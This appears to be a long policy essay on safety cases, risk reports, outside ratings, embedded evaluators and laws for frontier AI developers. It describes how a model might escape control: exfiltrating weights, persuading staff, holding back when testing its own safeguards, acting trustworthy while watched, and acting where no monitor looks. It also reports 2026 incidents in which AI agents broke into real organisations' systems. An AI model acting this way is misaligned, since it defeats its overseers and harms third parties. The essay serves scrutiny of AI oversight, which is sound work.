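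The developer might argue that the model is unable to escape. It builds a replica of its network and tells the model to break out, and the model fails 300 times out of 300. By the rule of thumb above, the model's chance of success is probably below 1% per attempt. That is not very reassuring if the developer runs the model 100,000 times a day. The developer must also show that the model was really trying. With enough tests, this argument can still be convincing for a weak model, but not for a superintelligence, which could hack its way out or talk an employee into helping.

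Alternatively, the developer might argue that its safeguards would stop the model. Suppose the model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and the company's network lets out only 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the model out would take 200 days, and staff inspect the outgoing traffic every morning. As evidence, the developer hires a team to get the file out by any means, and the team fails. This result is informative if the team is at least as resourceful as the model. No human team would be as resourceful as a superintelligence, an earlier AI system would be weaker, and a misaligned superintelligence asked to test its own safeguards could hold back. The argument keeps some force because the network limit works regardless of how clever the model is. But people still have to talk to the system and use what it produces for it to be worth running, and each of these contacts gives it an opportunity to get around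 the safeguards.

The remaining argument is that the developer can trust the model not to try to escape. The evidence would include how the developer trained it, what it does when escape looks easy, and anything researchers can learn from its internal workings. This argument could in principle hold for a superintelligence, since it does not depend on the system being weak. But a patient, untrustworthy model would behave like a trustworthy one for as long as it thought people were watching. The developer could settle the question by giving the system a real chance to escape, but the safety case is supposed to justify that risk before the developer takes it.

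According to Feakins and colleagues, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have sketched safety cases which argue that a model is unable to cause harm or that safeguards would prevent the harm. But nobody has published a convincing case for trusting a superintelligence.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues come from the older tradition of safety engineering, and they think AI researchers rely on its reputation without using enough of its methods. Advocates of AI safety cases point to their success in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification no longer applies if AI developers don't use the techniques that made safety cases work in those industries.

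Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly write about whether a finished model is safe to deploy, while in other industries a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests such as the one for bird strikes are only one step among many. In their view, no other safety-critical industry would accept that a system is safe just because nobody found a problem at the end.

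The 2026 incident at OpenAI supports this complaint, because the agents did their damage during training and evaluation, before any decision about deployment. However, a careful development process gives less assurance about a model than about an aircraft engine. An engineer knows fairly well what a stronger alloy will do to a turbine blade, but a developer who changes a model's training data often learns the effect only by testing the result.

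Feakins and colleagues also found errors of construction. In one published example, researchers gave evidence for the claim that an AI system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but left out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. This omission matters because spelling out the argument exposes hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that the model performed as well as it could in the tests.

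A badly made safety case may do harm. Engineers call a document that only confirms what a company wants to hear "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that safety cases for AI encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Cotra, whose position is close to Greenblatt's, thinks companies' claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove, so outsiders would do better to investigate important questions as scientists would and publish the evidence. The two approaches are compatible, since a safety case needs evidence, but Cotra is probably right that evidence is scarcer than safety cases.

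British regulation has a rule that a risk should be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest using this rule for frontier AI because otherwise even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem infinitely bad, and a risk assessment would make no progress. A developer that applied the rule honestly might have to stop building the system, since not building it is also a way to reduce the risk, and a delay of several years would hardly be a grossly disproportionate sacrifice when everyone's life is at stake.

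### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest current example of a safety case for a frontier developer's models. They grew out of a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

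Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the models the company had on 15 July, including one used only by its staff. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, because its models had become too capable for the best tests to measure.

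The argument about misalignment is unusually explicit. Anthropic sorts misalignment into three kinds: the kind it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind it considers the probability p that the misalignment occurs, the harm h to expect if it does, and the fraction u of the harm that nobody prevents. The total is

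risk = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

Anthropic did not calculate this sum. It argues in words that enough of the factors are small, and states how confident it is in each claim.

The most important premise is that the models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they are not good at deliberately defeating the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that models did badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down and of disguising what they were doing. If the premise is true, Anthropic can treat the absence of serious misbehaviour in its records as a sign that there is little to find. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims also depend on this premise and would fail without it.

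This is an argument from inability, so the best public example of a safety case depends heavily on a kind of argument that would fail for a superintelligence. Anthropic does not claim otherwise. The misalignment assessment covers only existing models, and one of the limitations it lists is that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the risk from these models is low but finds many of the arguments weak. He objects, for example, that the factors in the sum are not independent. Anthropic thinks it would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from widespread misalignment that it did not know about. Mowshowitz replies that such misalignment would by definition have escaped detection, so Anthropic would be unlikely to prevent the harm.

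Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw, and the safeguards normally fail to stop one harmful act in ten. If these failures are independent, the risk that both occur is 0.1%. But if flaws stay hidden mainly in places the safeguards do not cover, the safeguards might fail nine times in ten against such a flaw, and the risk would be 0.9%.

Mowshowitz's other main objection concerns the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic examined, which range from half-hearted work on safety research to interference with decisions in major governments. Anthropic judges this list sufficient. Mowshowitz compares it to a test whose questions the student has already seen, because a company can have answers to eight dangers it thought of and still be unprepared for a ninth. He considers the events at OpenAI an example of a danger outside the list, because much of the harm there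 was incidental and Anthropic's analysis concentrates on models that do harm on purpose.

The reports are still valuable, partly because Anthropic uses them to disclose embarrassing facts. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such disclosure, from August. For eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges between Claude and the company's contractors. Anthropic had not noticed this when it wrote its February report, and it later revised that report's verdict for the worse. A reader could have found every step of the February report's reasoning sound and still been misled, because one of the safeguards was not running everywhere. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the whole exercise, says he changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much more than it had to.

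### Marginal risk

Anthropic estimates both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk a company adds beyond what its rivals would create anyway. If two companies offer models that are equally helpful to a bioterrorist, the marginal risk from each is close to zero, because a terrorist who lost access to one could use the other.

Mowshowitz welcomes figures for both marginal and absolute risk, and both are useful, but only absolute risk can show that a plan is adequate. If five developers each created a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe, the total would be about 1%. If one of them closed and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 0.8%. But if the other four hired its staff, took over its customers and their combined risk rose by 0.2 percentage points as a result, the total would stay at about 1%. The closed company's marginal risk would then have been zero, and each of the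 other four could truthfully say the same about itself, even though the five together had created a 1% chance of catastrophe every year.

Marginal risk is also harder to establish. A company can inspect its own safeguards, but it mostly has to guess at its rivals', and it has to predict what those rivals would do if it stopped. A developer that wants to continue has an incentive to assume that its rivals would be reckless.

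### METR's objections

METR has reviewed several of these documents, and has often accepted Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting part of its reasoning. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and mainly objected that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

The most detailed criticism came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people's answers to such questions tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic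 had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR's objection to the logic was more serious. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but METR argued that AI could speed up research dangerously well before that. This was a good objection, and it soon became urgent. By November, METR was reporting that AI help had nearly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models improved.

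METR would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic was therefore right about the risk, but its report had not shown that it was right. That is tolerable when a model turns out to be weak, but the company could apply the same reasoning to a stronger model and be wrong. Waiting for public reports of trouble would also be a poor way to assess a system that could do irreversible harm.

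In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument about misalignment. They call the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not check its claims against other records. According to Mowshowitz, METR doubts the methodology but agrees that the risk is low.

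### What the 2026 incidents did to claims of control

Anthropic's own incidents in 2026 are a better test of arguments about safeguards than a reviewer's assessment on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

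Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that someone had misconfigured the test environment, and that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could evaluate them. The AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

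Any safety case for these evaluations would have included the false premise that the environment was sealed. Anthropic discovered the error through a search prompted by an incident at a rival company.

The incidents also bear on an argument in the August Risk Report. Anthropic reasons that a model would have to attempt many harmful actions to cause a catastrophe through internal use, that many of these attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, and that the company would therefore catch at least one. If monitors catch each attempt independently with probability d, the chance of catching at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − d)^n. With d at only 10% and 50 attempts, that chance is 99.5%, so even mediocre monitoring can be enough. But if all 50 attempts happen where there is no monitoring, d is zero and so is the chance of catching the model. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic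 would notice such attempts, given that it did not notice these incidents at the time. The developer most needs to publish the share of its models' activity that it monitors and how it knows it has not overlooked any activity.

Companies also have to explain such incidents correctly, or they will fix the wrong thing. According to a list of criticisms quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cases were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retracted this. In its August statement, Anthropic blames poor operational security but also faults the models for rationalising what they were doing and being willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. This account is better because the misconfiguration explains how the models got onto the internet but not why they then broke into other people's systems.

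None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and both companies made theirs public. The August Risk Report claims only that catastrophic harm is unlikely, and a few break-ins do not refute that. But they should lower confidence in the supporting claims about containment and monitoring, which would have to be much stronger for a more capable model.

The UN's scientific panel drew a similar conclusion from the OpenAI incident in a brief published on 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel called the incident an early warning of one route to loss of control, and warned that safeguards designed today may fail once AI systems can understand them and plan around them. The panel is right that stopping these agents offers no assurance about more capable ones, because the agents were stopped only because they lacked certain abilities. The panel showed that a developer needs new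 evidence for each stronger system, but it did not show that control of those systems must fail.

Collecting that evidence takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers show whether they are allowing enough by publishing how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. In 2026, OpenAI needed roughly two months to understand what its agents had done. If a company takes that long and its agents can help produce a stronger model in one month, its evidence will always describe a system it has already replaced.

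Rosenbacke and colleagues also want any company that calls a system safe to say what would show it to be unsafe. Anthropic could do this with its existing claims. For example, it could announce that its argument about monitoring no longer holds if an audit finds that more than a stated share of its models' work goes unmonitored. No model could then help train its successor until the company had repaired the argument. An audit result could therefore stop Anthropic from using a model in this way, whereas no review of its Risk Reports has been able to stop anything.

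## How outsiders assess the plans

Outside reviewers can compare the companies' plans, but they can't halt a training run. Since autumn 2026, a few have worked inside the companies. The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In its fourth edition, from July 2026, no company earned more than a D+ for existential safety.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Institute chose nine companies, mainly by their released models' rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek was no longer in the top ten, but the Institute kept it for one more edition. Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence are not among the nine, so neither has a grade.

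Staff at the Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Most of it came from public documents, and most of the rest came from a 35-question survey the Institute emailed to the companies in April. Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, who wants AI companies to meet a safety standard like the one for nuclear reactors, and David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal.

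Each reviewer graded the companies from A to F in the domains closest to their expertise. The Institute described what each grade should mean but let reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. It averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall grade. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, so a company with an A (4 points) in the other five domains and an F (0 points) in this one would still average about 3.3, a B+. The grade for this domain is therefore a better guide to a company's plan for superintelligence than the overall grade.

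### The grades for existential safety

The reviewers considered four indicators in this domain:

- the company's strategy for avoiding a catastrophe from AGI or superintelligence
- its monitoring and control of the models it uses internally
- the research it has published on preventing extreme risks
- its support for outside safety researchers, such as mentoring, money and access to models

On the Institute's scale, an A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, and a C requires a basic strategy. A D is for vague or incomplete plans, and an F means the company has no credible strategy. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the number of safety papers the Institute counted for each company from 2023 to May 2026.

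| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | 40 |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | F | 4 |
| xAI | D | F | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | 0 |

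The Institute writes that no company scored above a C- for existential safety, but the highest grade in its table is a D+. The Institute also found no numerical safety plan at any of the nine companies.

The Future of Life Institute's Index covered six companies in its first edition, in late 2024, and eight by December 2025. No company scored above a D for existential safety in the July 2025 edition. The best grade has since risen by a third of a letter, during a year in which AI systems took over much of the research at the leading companies.

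The overall grades are roughly comparable between the last two editions, because the Institute kept 35 of the indicators and almost the same panel. The two new indicators cover current harms from safety incidents and military use, so a lower overall grade doesn't necessarily mean worse planning. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

### The reviewers' reasons

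The reviewers for the Institute found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies. Several described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers welcomed Meta's new interest in existential safety but gave the company an F.

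One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". The reviewer added that interpretability addresses only "most" problems, apparently a reference to Dario Amodei's goal of having tools by 2027 that can reliably detect most problems in models. Focusing on a model's internals also neglects the circumstances in which people use it.

The reviewer is right that discovering a model is deceptive prevents nothing if the company keeps using it. But interpretability could help prevent harm at a company that had bound itself to withdraw any model that failed an interpretability test. The objection is therefore more about the lack of stop rules than about interpretability.

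A reviewer also argued against relying on alignment, on the grounds that the largest harms so far include cyberattacks and cases in which chatbots may have contributed to psychosis or suicide. In these cases, the reviewer said, alignment was arguably working "too well", because the models were too eager to please their users. This argument is weaker, because a developer that wants its model to protect a suicidal user but gets one that flatters the user has failed to align it.

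A reviewer also called chain-of-thought monitoring untrustworthy because a model's written reasoning may not be its real reasoning. This is too dismissive of a method that has often exposed models pretending to be aligned, even if it is becoming less dependable.

### How far to trust the grades

The Institute admits that it has trouble telling a company with a poor strategy from one that discloses little about a good one, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. These limits matter little when checking whether a company has published a plan, but they matter more when assessing internal monitoring, which a company can do well without telling anyone.

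The survey can reveal practices that companies' public documents leave out. Z.ai has published no plan for monitoring its internal models, but it told the Institute that it logs everything they produce, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, and checks suspicious outputs as they appear. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral might do the same, but they did not answer the survey. Neither did xAI, which had answered earlier ones. Answering is also an indicator under information sharing, so a company that does not answer loses credit there as well as the chance to supply evidence.

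Grades are hard to interpret because reviewers can weight the indicators as they choose. Suppose a reviewer thinks a company deserves an F for strategy, a D for monitoring, a B for research and a C for supporting outsiders. With equal weights, the average is (0 + 1 + 3 + 2)/4 = 1.5, or a D+, so a company can get a D+ without having a strategy. A reviewer who thinks only strategy matters would give the same company an F.

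According to the Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the other companies only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. For example, Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a British alignment programme. This work deserves credit, but it isn't a strategy. The reviewers did not simply count papers, since Google DeepMind has published more than OpenAI and got a lower grade.

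Small differences between grades mean little. If five reviewers graded this domain, one reviewer giving a C instead of an F would raise the average by 0.4 points, which is more than the difference between a D and a D+. Readers can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

The Future of Life Institute also has a stake in the result, because it campaigns on AI as well as producing the Index. It organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the Institute about building superintelligence, though this affects its score for information sharing, not existential safety.

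The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but several have strong views. In comments it published, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous", and Russell says the companies are planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell's claim goes further than the Institute's evidence, which shows that companies have given themselves more freedom to proceed, not that they intend to release a model they know to be unsafe.

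The main finding holds despite these problems, because readers can accept it without trusting the Institute. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, said much the same about the company. If the Institute had overlooked a company's published strategy, the company could refute the finding by linking to that strategy.

The grades are also out of date. The Institute stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI understood what its agents had done in the 2026 incident and published its autumn documents on monitoring, and before Anthropic delayed training its next model. These events might raise or lower the grades for monitoring. They would affect the grades on strategy less, because neither company has published a complete plan since then.

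### Other ratings

In a narrower study, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They gave less credit for saying that a company "may consider" something than for promising to do it. They include a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to exactly what it thinks is wrong, which isn't possible with the Institute's confidential grades.

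Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%, and the Canadian company Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could triple their scores by adopting measures already in use elsewhere. Copying would help least on superintelligence. On measures against loss of control, the median was 6% and the highest score was OpenAI's 30%.

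Scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The study also measures whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is adequate. A company gets credit for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, and it keeps the credit if it breaks the commitment. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework.

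Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework.

SaferAI also publishes ratings. In the 2025 round, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024. However, that first round covered all of a company's public documents, including its research, so a change in method may explain part of the drop.

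AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers a wider range of safety practices. According to Stelling and colleagues, it gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, although Meta scores slightly higher in their own study. The results are compatible because Meta's framework contained more specific promises about identifying threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind did much more of the research that AI Lab Watch also counts. Stein-Perlman last updated the project in September 2025.

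These ratings share sources, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of papers to assess research. If SaferAI or AI Lab Watch missed something, the Institute may have missed it too. All three also rely mainly on what companies choose to publish.

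### Evaluators inside the companies

Only someone with inside access can check whether a company follows its published safety plan. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early attempt, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR spend a month studying the risk that AI agents working inside the companies were misaligned. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but kept the right to approve any non-public information METR released.

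Until recently, most outside testers saw only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's 2026 incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor long before outsiders could test it. Testers who see only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does. Apollo, a nonprofit that studies scheming, does this kind of work and would benefit if companies accepted its argument, but the incident supports the argument.

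Anthropic gave METR much closer access in October 2026. Six METR employees now have desks and computers at the company and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions they publish, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the information and report what they conclude. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

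METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research showed the value and limits of such access. The evaluators had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, and to publish their main conclusions about risk freely. They listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss. This is better than leaving evidence out silently, because readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning.

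OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work is narrower in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. The team will examine four things:

- whether training rewards such behaviour
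- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which the nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI checking how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

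Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. OpenAI could still treat the projects as a first step towards keeping Altman's promise.

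Both arrangements can be measured against GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published a few weeks before they began. It recommends that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that they have a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The assessments should cover at least the monitoring of AI agents, the agents' permissions and security, and model alignment. OpenAI's projects with Apollo and Transluce are relevant to alignment, but the first ends after four months and the second after six weeks, so neither would cover a problem in a model that OpenAI trains next summer.

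The harshest criticism came before METR began working inside Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

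Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, since it can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it. The concern about independence is also serious, though METR's record is reassuring. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it free access to their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly, including in its review of the February risk report. A more distant evaluator would have fewer friends at the company, but few people outside this small community have the expertise to assess a frontier model.

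Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. It warns that their work may have limited value if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. This approach suits claims about current models, such as a claim that monitors cover all internal use. But if a company hasn't said how it will keep superintelligence under control, evaluators have no claim to test.

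### From evaluation to auditing

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, not only its models, because a model could pass every test and still be dangerous if, for example, the company's computers were easy to break into.

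Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the first, which they describe as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and say the most advanced ones should reach the second soon. They say the top two are not yet feasible.

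METR's access at Anthropic looks like a step towards the second level. It does not meet the proposal's other requirements, such as a mandatory break before people move between an auditor and a company, and standard contracts that prevent companies from choosing a lenient auditor. The proposal also includes a board to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron fraud. The new board would address much of Gyges's complaint, because it could strip a compromised auditor of its accreditation.

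Another good feature is that an audit's conclusions would expire once their assumptions stopped being true. For example, an audit of Anthropic's monitoring would lapse if the company gave its agents a new tool that the monitors did not cover. Without this rule, a company could keep citing an audit of a model it had already replaced.

Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get auditing work if companies adopted the proposal. This is a reason to have someone else set the standards, but not to reject audits, since the people who know how to do audits will usually be the ones who would profit from them.

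A company could still pass an audit without an existential-safety plan if it had not promised one, the industry had no practice of writing them, and no law required one.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for their frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

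A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law covers, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine therefore matters less than the lawsuit and publicity would. But the law could also have the unwelcome effect of encouraging companies to promise less, since they can break only the promises they make.

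New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers of the same size but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, all three laws require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a stop rule as soon as it became inconvenient and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and its justification.

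The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they are going ahead with it and why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe this justification no longer holds, and keep their records for at least ten years.

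Under the code, companies must assess risks including loss of control, and they may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these laws and codes comes to a stop rule, but each company sets its own standard for what is acceptable. The European Commission has more power to enforce its rules than the American states have to enforce theirs. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

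Neither these laws nor the code requires a plan for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute says it included existential strategy in the Index partly because the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. The laws concern the risks of particular models, so a developer can comply without saying what evidence it would need before building a system that could escape human control, or what it would do if it never got that evidence. When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework will have no reason to fail it for leaving those questions out.

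## Is it wrong to build superintelligence without a plan?

A developer can obey all of these laws and still be acting wrongly. The argument that it is has four premises:

1. The developer has reason to think its work carries a substantial chance of killing everyone.
2. It has no credible plan to make that chance small.
3. Imposing such a risk on people who have not agreed to it, without adequate precaution, is wrong.
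4. Nothing in the developer's situation excuses it.

If all four are true, the developer is doing wrong even if nobody is harmed, just as someone who fires a rifle blindly into a crowd does wrong even if every shot misses. The argument does not rule out superintelligence forever, since a developer could answer it by producing a credible plan or by stopping until it had one.

### Recklessness and negligence

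People are reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. They are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, even if they are unaware of the danger. For example, a driver who knows the brakes are failing and drives anyway is reckless. A driver who has skipped every service for five years and suspects nothing is negligent.

A charge of recklessness depends on a stronger version of premise one, in which the developer actually believes the risk is substantial. Negligence depends on premise two, because it concerns precautions the developer failed to take.

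Anthropic could hardly deny knowing about the risk. Its alignment researchers have described it publicly, and its share prospectus acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). Unlike investors, who can read the prospectus and decline to buy the shares, everyone else bears the same risk without a choice.

Dario Amodei has sometimes been less direct than his staff. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2026), describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei talked about Jacob Coxon's resignation instead. According to Soares, Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

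A chief executive who sincerely thought the risk was tiny would not be reckless, but he could still be negligent if his own head of alignment science put it above 10% and he never found out why. The same applies to Mistral's leaders, who play the risk down. This distinction awkwardly favors companies that keep quiet, because a company that warns the public supplies evidence of its own recklessness. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, and it seems fair to judge AI developers the same way.

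### Whether the risk is overstated

Some people who follow AI closely reject premise one. Decker writes that there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years. He thinks the most likely threat is an AI system that, like a cancer, evades the AI systems monitoring it long enough to do enormous damage, perhaps with biological weapons or by convincing governments that they are under nuclear attack.

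Even if Decker is right about the three years, this doesn't help the companies much, because safety research can easily take longer. A developer would therefore need its plan well before the danger arrived. Decker also describes a way AI could kill everyone and says companies must take costly measures to prevent it, which is close to accepting premise one for later systems.

Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, also rejects the most pessimistic view. He has worked on AGI since before the field had that name, and he calls the thesis of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that extinction is close to certain, "extremely incorrect". But someone could agree with him about the book and still put the risk at 5%, which is more than enough for the argument.

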